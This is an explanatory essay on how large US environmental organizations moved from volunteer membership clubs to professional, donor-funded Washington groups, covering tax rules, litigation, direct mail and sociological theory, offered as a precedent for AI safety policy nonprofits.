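# From membership clubs to "Big Green": the professionalization of environmental groups as a precedent for AI safety organizations

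## What is Big Green, and what trade is it said to have made?

"Big Green" is a nickname, usually an unfriendly one, for the largest environmental organizations in the United States, which have big budgets, professional staff and Washington offices. There is no official list, but the groups most often named are the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation, the Wilderness Society, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). Delaney (2023), in *The Group of Ten Meets for the First Time*, adds the Izaak Walton League, Friends of the Earth, the Environmental Policy Center and the National Parks and Conservation Association, whose leaders joined those of the other six in the 1980s in a coalition called the Group of Ten.

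The Big Green groups had different origins. The Sierra Club started in California in 1892 as a club of mountain walkers who also wanted the mountains protected. Audubon grew out of societies of bird lovers, the Izaak Walton League out of a club of anglers, and the National Wildlife Federation out of state associations of hunters and fishermen. Most of these were membership federations, national bodies made up of local or state chapters whose members meet and have a say in decisions. By contrast, scientists and lawyers founded EDF (1967) and NRDC (1970) to sue polluters and government agencies.

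Between the 1960s and the 1990s, the clubs came to look more like EDF and NRDC. Their work and decisions shifted from volunteers to paid, credentialed staff, a change called professionalization. In return the groups gained access, the ability to be heard by and bargain with lawmakers, officials or companies. A group has access when, for example, a committee's staff send its lobbyist a draft bill early enough for her to change it. Critics say the groups gave up mobilizing power, the ability to get many people to act together in ways decision-makers notice, by voting, calling, protesting or volunteering. On this account, members became donors who only sent money, which is known as checkbook membership.

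The charge applies to the large national groups, not environmentalism as a whole. Andrews and Edwards (2011), who studied local environmental organizations in North Carolina, argue that the familiar picture of a middle-class, professional movement working through legal and scientific expertise is no longer convincing. A national group could lose its ability to mobilize people while hundreds of local groups kept theirs.

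AI safety policy organizations are nonprofits that try to change law, government practice or company conduct to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, such as its use in making weapons or a loss of human control over it. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are two of the better known. Many of these organizations began with paid experts, grants and no chapters, which is roughly the structure the environmental groups reached after thirty years. The environmental record is therefore an inexact precedent, because the older groups lost a local membership that AI safety organizations may be failing to build in the first place.

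### What tax law allows

Most American advocacy groups are one of two kinds of nonprofit, each named after a paragraph of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts, and private foundations can fund it easily, but it may not support candidates for office and may do only a little lobbying. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization. It may lobby without limit for its purposes and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity, but its donors get no deduction.

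Under the older rule, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, which is a vague limit. Since 1976, charities have been able to choose a fixed schedule instead. A charity that does so may use for lobbying 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends each year and a declining share of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. It reaches that ceiling when it spends $17 million a year. Only a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means appealing to the general public to press legislators about a bill. Under this schedule, a charity that spends $100 million a year can use at most 1 percent of that for lobbying, including at most 0.25 percent for grassroots lobbying.

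Lawsuits, nonpartisan research and comments to an agency on a proposed regulation do not count against these limits. The rules thus make it easier for a charity to hire a lawyer or a scientist than to run a public campaign on legislation, and some of the drift that critics attribute to timidity may be a response to the tax rules. Those rules can't explain all of it, because many groups get around the limits by running a pair of organizations. The Sierra Club is a 501(c)(4) with a charitable foundation beside it, while EDF and NRDC are charities with 501(c)(4) action funds. A charity with a real membership also has more room to lobby, because asking its own members to call Congress counts as ordinary lobbying, under the larger allowance.

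### One charge, three claims

Critics tend to charge that the groups went to Washington and forgot how to fight. This charge combines at least three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that access crowds out organizing, because a group can't spend the same money and staff time on both. That is true if the budget is fixed, but a victory in court may bring in donors whose money pays for organizers. Even so, there is some reason to think it is hard for one organization to be strong at both. Pamela Oliver and Mark Furman studied the John Birch Society, a right-wing anti-communist organization, in 1989. According to *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list on social movements from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, they argued that groups mobilize action locally and money nationally. Local activists want their own projects and may resent sending money to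 headquarters, while the people who do send money often have no interest in local work.

Another claim is that access makes a group depend on the people who grant it. An official who returns a lobbyist's calls can stop returning them, so the group learns what not to say. Showing this requires finding positions that a group softened or dropped to keep its access. Friendly relations alone don't show it, since a group may get on well with a company because the company gave way.

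The last claim is that organizing is a skill, and an organization that does not use it loses it. One reason to take this seriously, from *Civic Associations That Work*, a study of local Sierra Club groups, is that what secures compliance from employees differs substantially from what wins commitment from volunteers. Someone who has spent fifteen years managing a policy staff has not been practicing how to win over volunteers. The claim matters because it bears on whether the trade is reversible, that is, whether a group that has lobbied for twenty years can still call out its members when lobbying fails. If it cannot, it will find out only after lobbying has failed.

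### Where the claims come from

The oldest version of the argument comes from Robert Michels's *Political Parties*, which appeared in English in 1915. Michels asked why even European socialist parties ended up under the control of a few leaders. He answered that a large organization needs people who know how to run it, and these people become full-time officials who control the information, the contacts and the party newspaper. Ordinary members have jobs and families and are mostly glad to leave the running of the party to them. The officials depend on the organization for their income, so its survival starts to matter more to them than its aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. According to Kleidman's (1994) restatement of the theory in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, such leaders act cautiously to keep the organization alive, avoid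 provoking elites and protect their careers, and they avoid strategies that need the grassroots.

Michels's "iron law of oligarchy" is only a tendency. Kleidman points to research on organizations where rank-and-file participation held up over time, and on others where the paid leaders were more radical than the volunteers. It would be useful to know when the tendency operates.

The American sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1973), in *The Trend of Social Movements in America*, dropped Michels's assumption that an organization starts with members. They began with the puzzle that the data showed no rise in participation in the 1960s, even though everybody seemed to be joining something. In a 1955 survey, 64 percent of American adults belonged to no voluntary association, and in 1962 it was still more than half. Turnout in 1968 was the lowest of the decade's presidential elections. They argued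 that funding had grown instead, from foundations, churches, and well-off people who answered appeals in the mail. That money allowed people to make a living, and even a career, out of social change.

This produced what they called the professional social movement. Its leaders work at it full time, and much of its money comes from outside the aggrieved group it claims to represent. It has few members or none, or members on paper only. It tries to give the impression of speaking for a constituency and to influence policy toward that constituency. One of their cases was the Citizens' Board of Inquiry into Hunger and Malnutrition, which put hunger on the agenda without involving hungry people. It used a trained staff, money from a trade union and several foundations, and a television documentary. Another was Common Cause, a general reform lobby with a staff of about 30 and 108,000 members who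 paid $15 each. The staff tried to get members to put pressure on lawmakers, but the members had no serious role in setting policy beyond withholding their dues.

The definition only partly fits the environmental groups. Many match it in having full-time leaders and paper members, but it is hard to say who would be outside the aggrieved group when the grievance is dirty air. McCarthy and Zald conceded that much of their argument was inferential and speculative, and they did not regard the professional form as a dead end. They thought an organization could turn into a movement of the older kind by attaching itself to a deep and lasting division in society, such as race, and building a united membership on it. Their example of the opposite was "Citizens for Clean Water", a narrow organization that might one day be left without an issue.

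In 1977, McCarthy and Zald's *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* generalized the argument. It rejected the usual assumption that movements grow and shrink with people's frustrations, and looked instead at where organizations get their resources and how they deal with the media, the authorities and one another. Later scholars often cite the article for the view that only resources matter. The University of Wisconsin–Madison list describes some of the article's hypotheses as useful and others as clearly wrong.

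Their work bears most directly on financial dependence. They argued that an organization that serves one population with another population's money will ultimately answer to the people who pay. They cited a survey of corporate giving in which the money went mainly to groups such as the Urban League and the NAACP, while only three firms gave to organizations that businessmen thought more militant. A later study of the civil rights movement by J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert found, in Kleidman's summary, that elites funded moderate and fairly professional groups over radical grassroots ones. This is good evidence that funders choose moderate groups, but weaker evidence that money makes a group moderate. It is weaker still as evidence about political access, because a senator who meets with a group is not necessarily funding it. A test of the claim on environmental groups has to separate funders'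 choice of groups, the influence of money and the influence of access.

Kleidman argued that paid staff have no single effect on volunteers. Staff can erode volunteer activism, substitute for it, or help it along. He compared three American peace campaigns: the Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936–37, the campaign against atomic testing of 1957–63, and the nuclear freeze campaign of 1979–86, in which he had been active. In each he found a mixture of these effects. For example, staff might train volunteers well while keeping them out of decisions.

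Kleidman's history also gives mixed evidence on whether professionalized groups lose the ability to mobilize people. Between campaigns, a few small organizations with paid professionals and a handful of volunteers kept the peace movement going. Their staff launched mass campaigns three times, so the ability to mobilize had evidently survived, but each time they created separate organizations to do it. Kleidman argues that one reason was that an organization built to keep a cause alive may be unable to absorb a large influx of volunteers. The campaign organizations, in turn, could not keep their volunteers through political setbacks.

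The best-known case for professionalization comes from the abortion-rights movement. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 article *The Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* compared many pro-choice organizations and distinguished the entrepreneurs who found organizations from the professionals who stabilize them. The movement is a good test because it won so much so early. Supporters had less reason to turn out after the Supreme Court legalized abortion in 1973, and Michels's view implies that the staffed organizations would then become complacent and irrelevant. But *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, drawing on Staggenborg, reports that national groups such as NARAL became more professional and formal, which helped them keep going, lobby and litigate. Meanwhile, local activists protected clinics and escorted women into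 them. Kleidman interprets Staggenborg's evidence as showing that volunteers did more and lasted longer because professionals trained and coordinated them. Staggenborg's book *The Pro-Choice Movement* (1995) follows the story through the 1980s and also gives professional leadership and formal structure a large part in it.

*Organizational Dominance and its Consequences (2012)* reports that professionalization helped movements such as the pro-choice movement survive but went along with less innovation in tactics and strategy. Opponents of the pro-choice groups also blockaded clinics and in some cases murdered people who worked in them, and these attacks drew many recruits to the groups. Environmental groups could not count on such help to the same degree. It is difficult to say how much of the pro-choice movement's survival was due to its professionals and how much to the reaction against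 its opponents.

*Replacing Members with Managers?* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner 2011) found no rise since the 1960s in the proportion of advocacy groups without members, although all of this theory treats professional organizations as a growing share of the whole. (The second author is the McCarthy of 1973.) TheEVIDENCE came from the *Encyclopedia of Associations*, a directory of national organizations, for 1965 to 1997. In the three fields the paper examined closely, peace, women's issues and human rights, groups without members had not displaced membership groups. If anything, membership groups seemed to provide a base for founding groups without members.

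That seriously weakens the idea that managers replaced members across American civic life, but it mostly doesn't apply to Big Green. The three fields did not include environmental groups, and this kind of count classifies the Sierra Club as a membership organization whether its members run it or only fund it. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the members of modern associations may have become much like the supporters of groups without members, and that they could not settle this with their data.

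## How did conservation clubs become Washington organizations?

Volunteers ran the Sierra Club from San Francisco for its first sixty years, with hardly any professional managers. Most people joined to go hiking. From 1901 the Club took members into the mountains on annual "high trips" lasting several weeks, and many of its later leaders rose through these outings. In the early years, members could settle a dispute among their leaders. When San Francisco wanted to dam the Hetch Hetchy valley in Yosemite National Park, the Club's president, John Muir, opposed the dam and its vice president supported it. The board put the question to all 1,300 members. Of the 750 who voted, 589 sided with Muir, but Congress approved the dam in 1913. *Partners No More* (Morag-Levine, 2003) traces how the Club later came to sue the government.

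The Club also had access to federal officials long before it had a Washington staff. Between the world wars, the heads of the Forest Service and the National Park Service were honorary vice presidents of the Club, and Club directors sat on the Forest Service's advisory board. The Forest Service relied on the Club to lobby Congress for its budget. Many of these men had become friends on the trail. After Hetch Hetchy, the Club did not campaign publicly against another development project until the 1950s. Some of this restraint was sincere, since Club leaders and foresters mostly agreed about what conservation meant. Even so, the volunteer club fits fairly well the charge that access makes a group dependent on the people who grant it.

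David Brower, a paid employee, did the most to end this arrangement. He became the Club's first executive director in 1952, largely to run a campaign against a dam in Dinosaur National Monument. He dismayed several of the volunteer directors by accusing the Forest Service of "blatant dishonesty" over a logging plan near Mammoth Lakes, California. In 1959, the board told everyone who spoke for the Club not to criticize the "motives, integrity, or competence" of an official or agency. Brower called this the gag rule. The volunteer directors were more cautious than their employee, the opposite of what Michels would have expected.

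### The Grand Canyon advertisements

The board was also worried about taxes. In the 1950s, the Club had helped create a separate body, Trustees for Conservation, to lobby in its place so that gifts to the Club would stay tax-deductible. Brower was less careful, and on June 9, 1966, the Club ran full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* against two proposed dams in the Grand Canyon. According to the Sierra Club's *In Appreciation*, an obituary of the advertising man Jerry Mander, readers flooded Congress and the interior secretary with angry letters and coupons from the advertisements.

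The next day, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) hand-delivered a letter warning the Club that gifts made from that date on might not be tax-deductible. The Sierra Club Bulletin (1966) protested that the advertisements had cost less than 1 percent of the year's budget, and that neither the IRS nor the courts had ever defined how much lobbying was "substantial". It also passed on a rumor, which it called probably unverifiable, that a congressional supporter of the dams had contacted the Treasury. The IRS commissioner denied that the Club's views had anything to do with the letter. Whatever the motive, the letter gave large donors reason to stop giving at once, so the Club was penalized before the investigation.

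The Sierra Club Foundation describes a two-year legal battle that ended with an IRS ruling against the Club, while the Capital Research Center, a conservative watchdog, dates the revocation of the Club's tax-deductible status to 1966. The Foundation, a separate charity, then took in the deductible gifts.

The ruling had opposite effects on the Sierra Club and on other groups. The Club got much free publicity, its membership doubled within three years, and it no longer had to limit its lobbying to protect its deductible status. Groups that still had that status saw that they could lose it. Andy Kerr, a veteran conservationist, argues in *The Public Lands Conservation Movement* that guarding this status has badly hampered conservation groups. But T.J. Graff, an EDF staff member, recalls in *Development of a Leading Environmental NGO* (2001) that EDF and similar groups turned to confrontation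 in the courts because tax law restricted how much they could lobby.

Brower lost his job in 1969, soon after his victory over the dams. His departure followed a long quarrel over a nuclear power plant at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast. The board had accepted the site as a compromise with the utility, and 70 percent of the members' votes upheld that decision. Brower then founded Friends of the Earth.

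### Getting into court

A court will hear a case only from someone with standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the outcome. Conservation groups that wanted to challenge a government decision had to show a specific injury to themselves or their members, and caring about the land was not enough. This rule began to change after the utility Consolidated Edison sought to build a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. A coalition of local citizens and clubs challenged the federal license. In the 1965 *Scenic Hudson* decision, a federal appeals court held that they had standing to do so as "private attorneys general", or citizens enforcing the law on the public's behalf.

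In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), the Supreme Court limited environmental groups' standing to sue. The Sierra Club had sued to stop a ski resort at Mineral King, in the Sierra Nevada, and claimed standing purely as a defender of nature. The Court ruled that the Club lacked standing because it had not shown that the resort would harm the Club or any of its members. The practical lesson was to name a member who used the place the group wanted to protect. This made even passive members legally useful, since a group with members all over the country could usually find one who hiked there.

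Morag-Levine rejects the "floodgate" model, which holds that conservationists had been waiting to sue and did so once the courts let them in. Before *Scenic Hudson*, the Sierra Club had joined only one conservation lawsuit, in 1962. That suit failed largely for lack of standing, but one failed suit doesn't show that many others were waiting. The Club also kept out of sight in *Scenic Hudson* until after the victory, and Brower recalled that the board scolded him for allocating $1,500 to keep a lawyer on the case.

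Mineral King shows how far attitudes had moved. In 1947 the Club itself had suggested the valley for a ski resort, as an alternative to a site it wanted to save. Two decades later it went to court against its old partner, the Forest Service, over the same valley. In a 1971 survey, two-thirds of members strongly agreed that lawsuits and lobbying were appropriate for the Club, and only 5 percent thought that litigation was not. About half of the membership had joined in the previous two years, so much of this change came from new members rather than from old members changing their minds.

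Morag-Levine's argument is convincing for the older clubs but less convincing for groups founded to sue, because those groups would have had little to do without the rulings on standing.

The Mineral King suit is also evidence that legal work doesn't always crowd out organizing. Michael McCloskey, who succeeded Brower, said the Club hoped the suit would delay the resort and give it time to "gear up political action". The Club lost in the Supreme Court, but developers never built the resort.

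### Scientists, lawyers and the Ford Foundation

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) grew out of a dispute over mosquito control. In the mid-1960s, a county commission on Long Island was spraying the insecticide DDT, which was harming ospreys and other birds. A local lawyer, Victor Yannacone, and a few scientists took the commission to court and got a temporary injunction, which the judge left in place for a year. One of the scientists says in EDF's *Remembering pioneer Charles Wurster* that the commission had no biologist to answer them.

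The New Yorkers behind this effort, including Yannacone, whose motto was "Sue the bastards!", first wanted to create a litigation arm inside the Audubon Society. Audubon's leaders refused, saying that activist lawsuits had no place in a traditional conservation organization. So in 1967 ten people met at Brookhaven National Laboratory and incorporated EDF, which had no office, staff, members or bylaws.

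EDF's prospectus of about 1970, quoted by the Stony Brook University Libraries, argued that scientific knowledge influences policy far more as testimony from a witness stand than through journals or advisory panels. A witness has to answer questions under oath, and a judge can order an agency to stop. EDF's scientists were at first volunteers, mostly professors and government researchers, but paid scientists, lawyers and economists soon joined them. Judges threw out several of EDF's early suits, but by Graff's account the government banned most uses of DDT within six years, largely in response to EDF's case.

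Lawyers founded NRDC, and several of them, including David Sive, had worked on the Storm King case. Meanwhile, a group of Yale law students around Gus Speth was looking for money to start an environmental law firm. The Ford Foundation brought the two groups together in 1969. Yearley (2023) writes in *Natural Resources Defense Council Is Founded* that Ford required NRDC to take in the students as a condition of funding, but SNAC's archival directory entry, *Natural Resources Defense Council*, calls this a recommendation. NRDC opened in 1970, the year of the first Earth Day.

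Credentials mattered from the start. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin, 2015) cites a letter in which Speth described a telephone call about the students' proposal. The proposal's details did not especially impress the caller, but the students' résumés did, so much that "our eyes popped out".

Ford's money allowed the new groups to hire lawyers before they had much of a membership. The Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association critical of this program, puts Ford's first grant to NRDC at $410,000 and its total grants to NRDC by 1977 at $2.6 million. Ford also gave $100,000 to an Audubon fund for suits over DDT, although Audubon had refused to house the litigators. The association also cites a 1975 survey of 86 public-interest law groups, not all of them environmental. The survey found that the groups had received $61 million over five years, more than half of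 it from Ford, and employed 589 salaried attorneys.

Relying on foundations carried its own risk. Sabin records that Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee that writes tax law, wrote twice to the Ford Foundation's president in 1969 about the foundation's reported plan to fund environmental lawyers. In 1970, the IRS refused NRDC's request for tax-exempt status for its legal work and threatened all the law groups that depended on foundation grants. Prominent lawyers and politicians protested, and the IRS backed down within the year.

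NRDC's supporters defended it as a respectable alternative to street protest. A Yale tax professor told the Treasury secretary that the students were a fine example of working within established institutions at a time when many campuses were in despair. The dean of another law school wrote that firms like NRDC helped his faculty persuade students that violence was unnecessary. This defense is somewhat awkward for a group that may later want people to protest.

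How much Ford controlled its grantees is disputed. *Sue the Bastards?*, an August 2026 conference paper that draws on grant documents, argues that Ford attached coercive conditions to its money for EDF. Still, the young law groups held up the Alaskan oil pipeline for more than three years and blocked highways, airports and power plants.

The movement may have lost allies because of these victories. According to a summary on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, Sabin argues that attacks on projects such as the pipeline, which gave jobs to white working-class men, helped split the Democratic Party's coalition. If he is right, the groups lost some of their potential to mobilize people because of whom they sued, and hiring more organizers would not have fixed that.

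### Laws that needed specialists

Congress passed most of the country's main environmental laws within about ten years, including the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, the Clean Water Act of 1972, the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and two 1976 laws on toxic chemicals and hazardous waste. Each law gave outside groups work that continued long after the vote.

Much of this work is rulemaking. Congress might tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit a pollutant without setting the limit. The EPA then publishes a draft regulation, supported by hundreds of pages of data, and anyone may send comments before a deadline, often 60 days later. The agency has to answer the important objections. If a group later challenges the regulation in court, the judges mostly consider only the rulemaking record, so they may refuse to hear an objection that nobody raised before the deadline.

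Permits and lawsuits are another source of work. Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit lasts at most five years. A group that wants stricter limits has to check the plant's figures each time the permit comes up for renewal. Several of the laws also allow citizen suits, in which a private person can sue a polluter for breaking the law or the EPA for failing to do something the law requires. Yearley reports that one NRDC lawyer, Richard Ayres, filed 35 of the first 40 lawsuits connected with the Clean Air Act amendments.

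Volunteers could do some of this work. After *Scenic Hudson*, many lawyers brought cases for the Sierra Club without pay, and its volunteer legal committee took on the Mineral King dispute. But these volunteers had law degrees, and a lawsuit over one valley eventually ends. A volunteer with a job can't easily read every draft regulation on sulfur dioxide for ten years. No good count exists of how much technical work volunteers attempted and dropped, so the claim that they could not keep up rests mostly on the nature of the work and on whom the groups hired.

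The Sierra Club's Washington office grew from one full-time employee in 1970 to seventeen in 1986, according to The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16*. By 1986 the Wilderness Society had a fourteen-person division for economics and resource planning. Its director liked to cite a government study which found that timber sales from the national forests had cost taxpayers $621 million in a year, once road building and other expenses were included. The Sierra Club's executive director told the magazine that a congressman responds more readily to such numbers than to someone who just doesn't like seeing trees cut down.

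Friends of the Earth laid off most of its staff in 1985 and moved from San Francisco to Washington. Brower, its founder, fought the move because he thought it would turn the organization into just another lobbying group, and he resigned from the board the next year.

The office had seventeen people, a small staff for a club that then had 377,000 members, and it did more than lobby. The Club had a computerized index of its members by congressional district, which made it easier to get letters to the senators and representatives who mattered. A professional staff can therefore help members act, at least by making it easier for them to write to Congress.

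Professional management could also get in the way of organizing. The Radioactive Waste Campaign, based in New York, was part of the Sierra Club until October 1986. It left partly because the Club required it to pay salaries on a clubwide scale that it could not afford, and partly because the Club restricted door-to-door canvassing. These look like the ordinary rules of a large employer, and may have had nothing to do with pleasing politicians.

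### The Group of Ten and the Reagan administration

On January 21, 1981, the day after Ronald Reagan's inauguration, the heads of nine environmental organizations met at a restaurant near the White House. The head of a tenth joined later, and the coalition became known as the Group of Ten. According to Delaney, an officer of the Henry P. Kendall Foundation had organized the meeting, and the hosts were funders who wanted to put millions of dollars into the common cause. The groups were represented by chief executives, whereas a coalition of the Sierra Club and Audubon in 1920 would have had to include volunteers.

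Reagan had promised to shrink the government. His interior secretary, James Watt, wanted more drilling, mining and logging on public land, and the groups feared that the administration would undo the environmental laws of the 1970s. Kraft (2001), in *Influence of American NGOs on Environmental Decisions and Policies*, judges that the effort to undo them failed on the whole. The main statutes survived, and Congress passed another hazardous-waste law in 1984 with the groups' support. But the groups did not prevent the administration from sharply cutting the budgets and staffs of the agencies that enforced these laws. Government support for environmental research also fell.

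Delaney probably gives the coalition too much credit for the laws' survival. Repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses, and Democrats controlled the House of Representatives throughout Reagan's presidency. Polls also showed strong public concern about pollution. The professional staffs surely helped, because they knew the laws in detail and could sue when an agency ignored them, but it is hard to say how much.

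The fight drew on popular anger, but it left the groups more professional. According to The Nation, Watt's unpopularity increased some groups' membership by as much as 90 percent. Kraft reports that the groups used their larger budgets to hire economists, lawyers and specialists in water quality and toxic chemicals. They needed such people more than before because the Reagan years left a lasting demand that environmental rules pass an economic test. By 1986, Donald Hodel was interior secretary. Brower thought Hodel was doing the same work for Reagan as Watt had, but complained that he lacked "the quality of making environmentalists mad enough to build our membership".

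In the mid-1980s, the Group of Ten also began meeting with the heads of companies such as Du Pont, Exxon Chemical, Dow and Monsanto. In 1985 it published a joint program, *An Environmental Agenda for the Future*, with sections on subjects from nuclear issues to population growth. The coalition stopped meeting formally at the end of the decade.

Much of the new organizing in those years took place in local groups. The Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Wastes was working with 1,300 of them in 1986, about 1,000 of which had formed since the start of 1984. The Nation quotes McCloskey, by then the Sierra Club's chair, as saying that in the 1970s the Club "could generate hardly any mail" about toxic waste. Now people at home were pushing the national organizations to act. This makes it hard to argue simply that Washington offices destroyed the movement's ability to mobilize people, because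 the national groups had little of that ability on toxic waste to begin with. People turned out when someone proposed to bury or burn waste near their homes, and some of their leaders complained that the national groups ignored them.

### Audubon goes back to the field

By the mid-1990s, many national leaders were talking about a return to the grassroots, but the National Audubon Society was one of the few organizations to act. It had already adopted a plan for more local activism and closer ties among its scattered parts. Two managers from the Nature Conservancy, John Flicker and Eric Draper, took over in the winter of 1995–96 and began to carry out the plan. They offered a buyout to every employee over 55 or with more than ten years' service, and they added field staff. Draper ran the Washington office from his home in Florida.

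High Country News, a newspaper covering the American West, described the results in late 1996. Audubon's Everglades program had grown from four employees to twelve, while its forest program was down to one, although members had voted to make both high priorities. Brock Evans, a well-known forest lobbyist, was among those who took the buyout. Critics said that the new managers were consolidating power and favoring Florida, where both had worked. A chapter activist in Washington State wondered whether people trained at the Nature Conservancy, which protects land mainly by buying it, would be comfortable with lawsuits or with a democratic organization. One former employee could not tell whether Audubon could help local groups or was using them as "cover for doing nothing".

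Moving money out of Washington does not by itself give members more say. An employee whom headquarters sends to Florida may help the chapters there to act, or may simply do the work that someone else used to do from Washington. Audubon's managers also seem to have chosen between two of the members' priorities without asking them.

The Sierra Club was also changing, mainly by putting more effort into elections. Apart from such changes, High Country News thought the large groups had only postured until then, mainly because they lacked money, with lack of will a close second. Lack of money is a plausible reason, because an organization that keeps its Washington office while funding field offices has to pay for both. If it closes the Washington office, it gives up work that nobody in the chapters is ready to take over. Activists also pointed out that local groups were chronically short of money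 and time.

EDF and NRDC had begun as law-and-science organizations and had no federation of chapters to revive, so turning to the grassroots would have meant building something new. EDF's board chose its own members. When an EDF vice president set up an email network in 1996 to involve supporters more, activists elsewhere were alarmed because they suspected EDF wanted to drum up support for a weaker Endangered Species Act.

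## How did members become donors who never meet?

The national groups grew fast while they were hiring lawyers and lobbyists. The Sierra Club went from about 20,000 members in 1959 to 650,000 in 1991. Many of the new members joined by mailing a check in response to a letter, and they might never do anything else as members.

Most of the figures up to 1991 in the table below come from Kirkpatrick Sale's history *The Green Revolution* (1993), as given in UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*. The Greenpeace figures and the other figures for 1993 are from High Country News' *Some groups hot, some not*. EDF's 1994 figure is from the Los Angeles Times' *Environmental Movement Struggling as Clout Fades* (1994), and the Sierra Club's 2003 figure is from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Natural Selection* (2003). The Sierra Club's latest count is from its *Letter From Executive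 Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage* (2025). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Group | About 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 1991 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Audubon Society | 41,000 (1962) | 81,500 | 400,000 | 600,000 | – |
| Izaak Walton League | 52,000 (1966) | 53,600 | 52,000 | 50,000 | – |
| National Wildlife Federation | 271,000 (1966) | 540,000 | 818,000 | 5.6 million (probably with affiliates and supporters) | – |
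| Sierra Club | 20,000 (1959) | 113,000 | 165,000 | 650,000 | 750,000 (2003); 3.38 million "members and supporters", including email lists (2025) |
| Wilderness Society | 27,000 (1962) | 54,000 | 50,000 | 350,000 | 300,000 (1993) |
| EDF | – | – | – | 150,000 | 250,000 (1994) |
| NRDC | – | – | – | 170,000 | 170,000 (1993) |
| Greenpeace USA | – | – | – | 2.5 million (1990) | 1.7 million (1993) |

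"Member" has no fixed meaning in these counts. Bosso and Guber had to put "members" and "supporters" in one column in *Maintaining Presence*, their 2005 survey of the national groups. The National Wildlife Federation's jump to 5.6 million almost certainly reflects a wider definition that includes members of state affiliates and other supporters. Mother Jones' *Fourth Wave* (1995) called Greenpeace USA the largest environmental group, which hardly makes sense if the Federation had 5.6 million members in the ordinary sense. Sale's total of 7.8 million for the Group of Ten falls to about 2.2 million without the Federation.

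### The arithmetic of direct mail

Direct mail means sending appeals to strangers in bulk. A group rents or swaps a list of names, such as the subscribers to a nature magazine or the donors to a similar cause. It tests a few versions of a letter on a small sample, then sends the most successful version to everyone else on the list.

Suppose, using hypothetical round numbers, that a group mails 100,000 letters at 50 cents each, and 1 percent of the recipients send $25. The group has spent $50,000 to raise $25,000. If each renewal brings in $20 after the cost of asking, whether the group recovers its $25,000 loss depends on how many of those 1,000 donors renew each year.

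| Balance on the mailing | 60 percent renew | 50 percent renew |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | −$25,000 | −$25,000 |
| After one year of renewals | −$13,000 | −$15,000 |
| After two years | −$5,800 | −$10,000 |
| After three years | −$1,480 | −$7,500 |
| After four years | +$1,112 | −$6,250 |
| In the long run | +$5,000 | −$5,000 |

If 60 percent of the donors renew each year, the group recovers its loss in the fourth year of renewals. At 50 percent it never does, because all the renewals together bring in only $20,000. For a yearly renewal rate *r*, total renewals are worth $20,000 × *r*/(1 − *r*), so the mailing makes money only when *r* is above five-ninths, or about 56 percent. Real donors are less uniform than this. New donors usually drop out faster than old ones, and occasionally a donor leaves the group a bequest large enough to pay for many letters.

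The response to the first letter matters just as much. If 1.5 percent of recipients give instead of 1 percent, the opening loss falls to $12,500, and the group recovers it in the first year even when only half the donors renew. If 0.8 percent give, the group never recovers its loss, even at a 60 percent renewal rate. Fundraisers therefore have good reason to care about a few more donors per thousand letters, and a frightening letter may well bring them in.

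A threat is also easier to describe when there is a person to blame. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, many groups doubled or tripled their memberships in the early Reagan years, when James Watt ran the Interior Department. *Greens now pay the price for the excesses of success* (Baden and O'Brien, 1994) repeats the joke that God sent Watt to save the environmental movement. The method is still in use. A Sierra Club appeal of October 2026 names President Trump and his allies, warns of threats to Yosemite, and asks for 640 new members by midnight on October 30 to represent 640 million acres of public land (summarized in *Sierra Club Launches Fall Drive, Warns of Public Lands Rollbacks Under Trump*, 2026). The threat need not be invented, but a slow problem with no one to blame, such as a badly drafted permit rule, is a poor subject for a fundraising letter even if it does great harm.

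Baden and O'Brien, who favor property rights and markets over regulation, go further and accuse the groups of exaggerating or fabricating crises to recruit members. They offer little evidence for this, and they include global warming among the distorted issues, a judgment that now looks wrong. But their point about incentives is sound, because a fundraiser who tests letters against one another will tend to choose the alarming one, even without meaning to mislead anyone.

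Direct mail also forces a group to keep recruiting. At a 60 percent renewal rate, a group with 500,000 members loses 200,000 of them a year. To replace them, it has to send 20 million letters at a cost of $10 million, and the new donors' first gifts cover half of that. Such a group will find it hard to shift money from mailing to organizers, because its income would start to fall within a year.

### Why anyone pays at all

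In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups of people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Clean air reaches everyone in a city, including those who gave nothing to the campaign for it. If cleaner air is worth $500 to a resident, and her $25 gift raises the campaign's chance of success by one in a million, her expected benefit from the gift is a twentieth of a cent. She is better off keeping the money and letting others pay, which is called free riding. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays, even though they would all be better off if everyone did.

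Olson's main remedy was the selective incentive, a benefit that only contributors get. The old Sierra Club's mountain trips were an excellent one. Later groups offered magazines, calendars and discounts. According to the Los Angeles Times, Audubon was giving a free membership in 1994 to anyone who bought a teddy bear named Nature Bear.

Hikes and mailed gifts, such as teddy bears, are incentives with very different effects on an organization. Members meet on hikes, and some of them become leaders, while a gift sent by post doesn't introduce them to anyone. Members with friends in the club also have a reason to stay when its cause goes out of fashion, whereas a donor can leave without anyone noticing.

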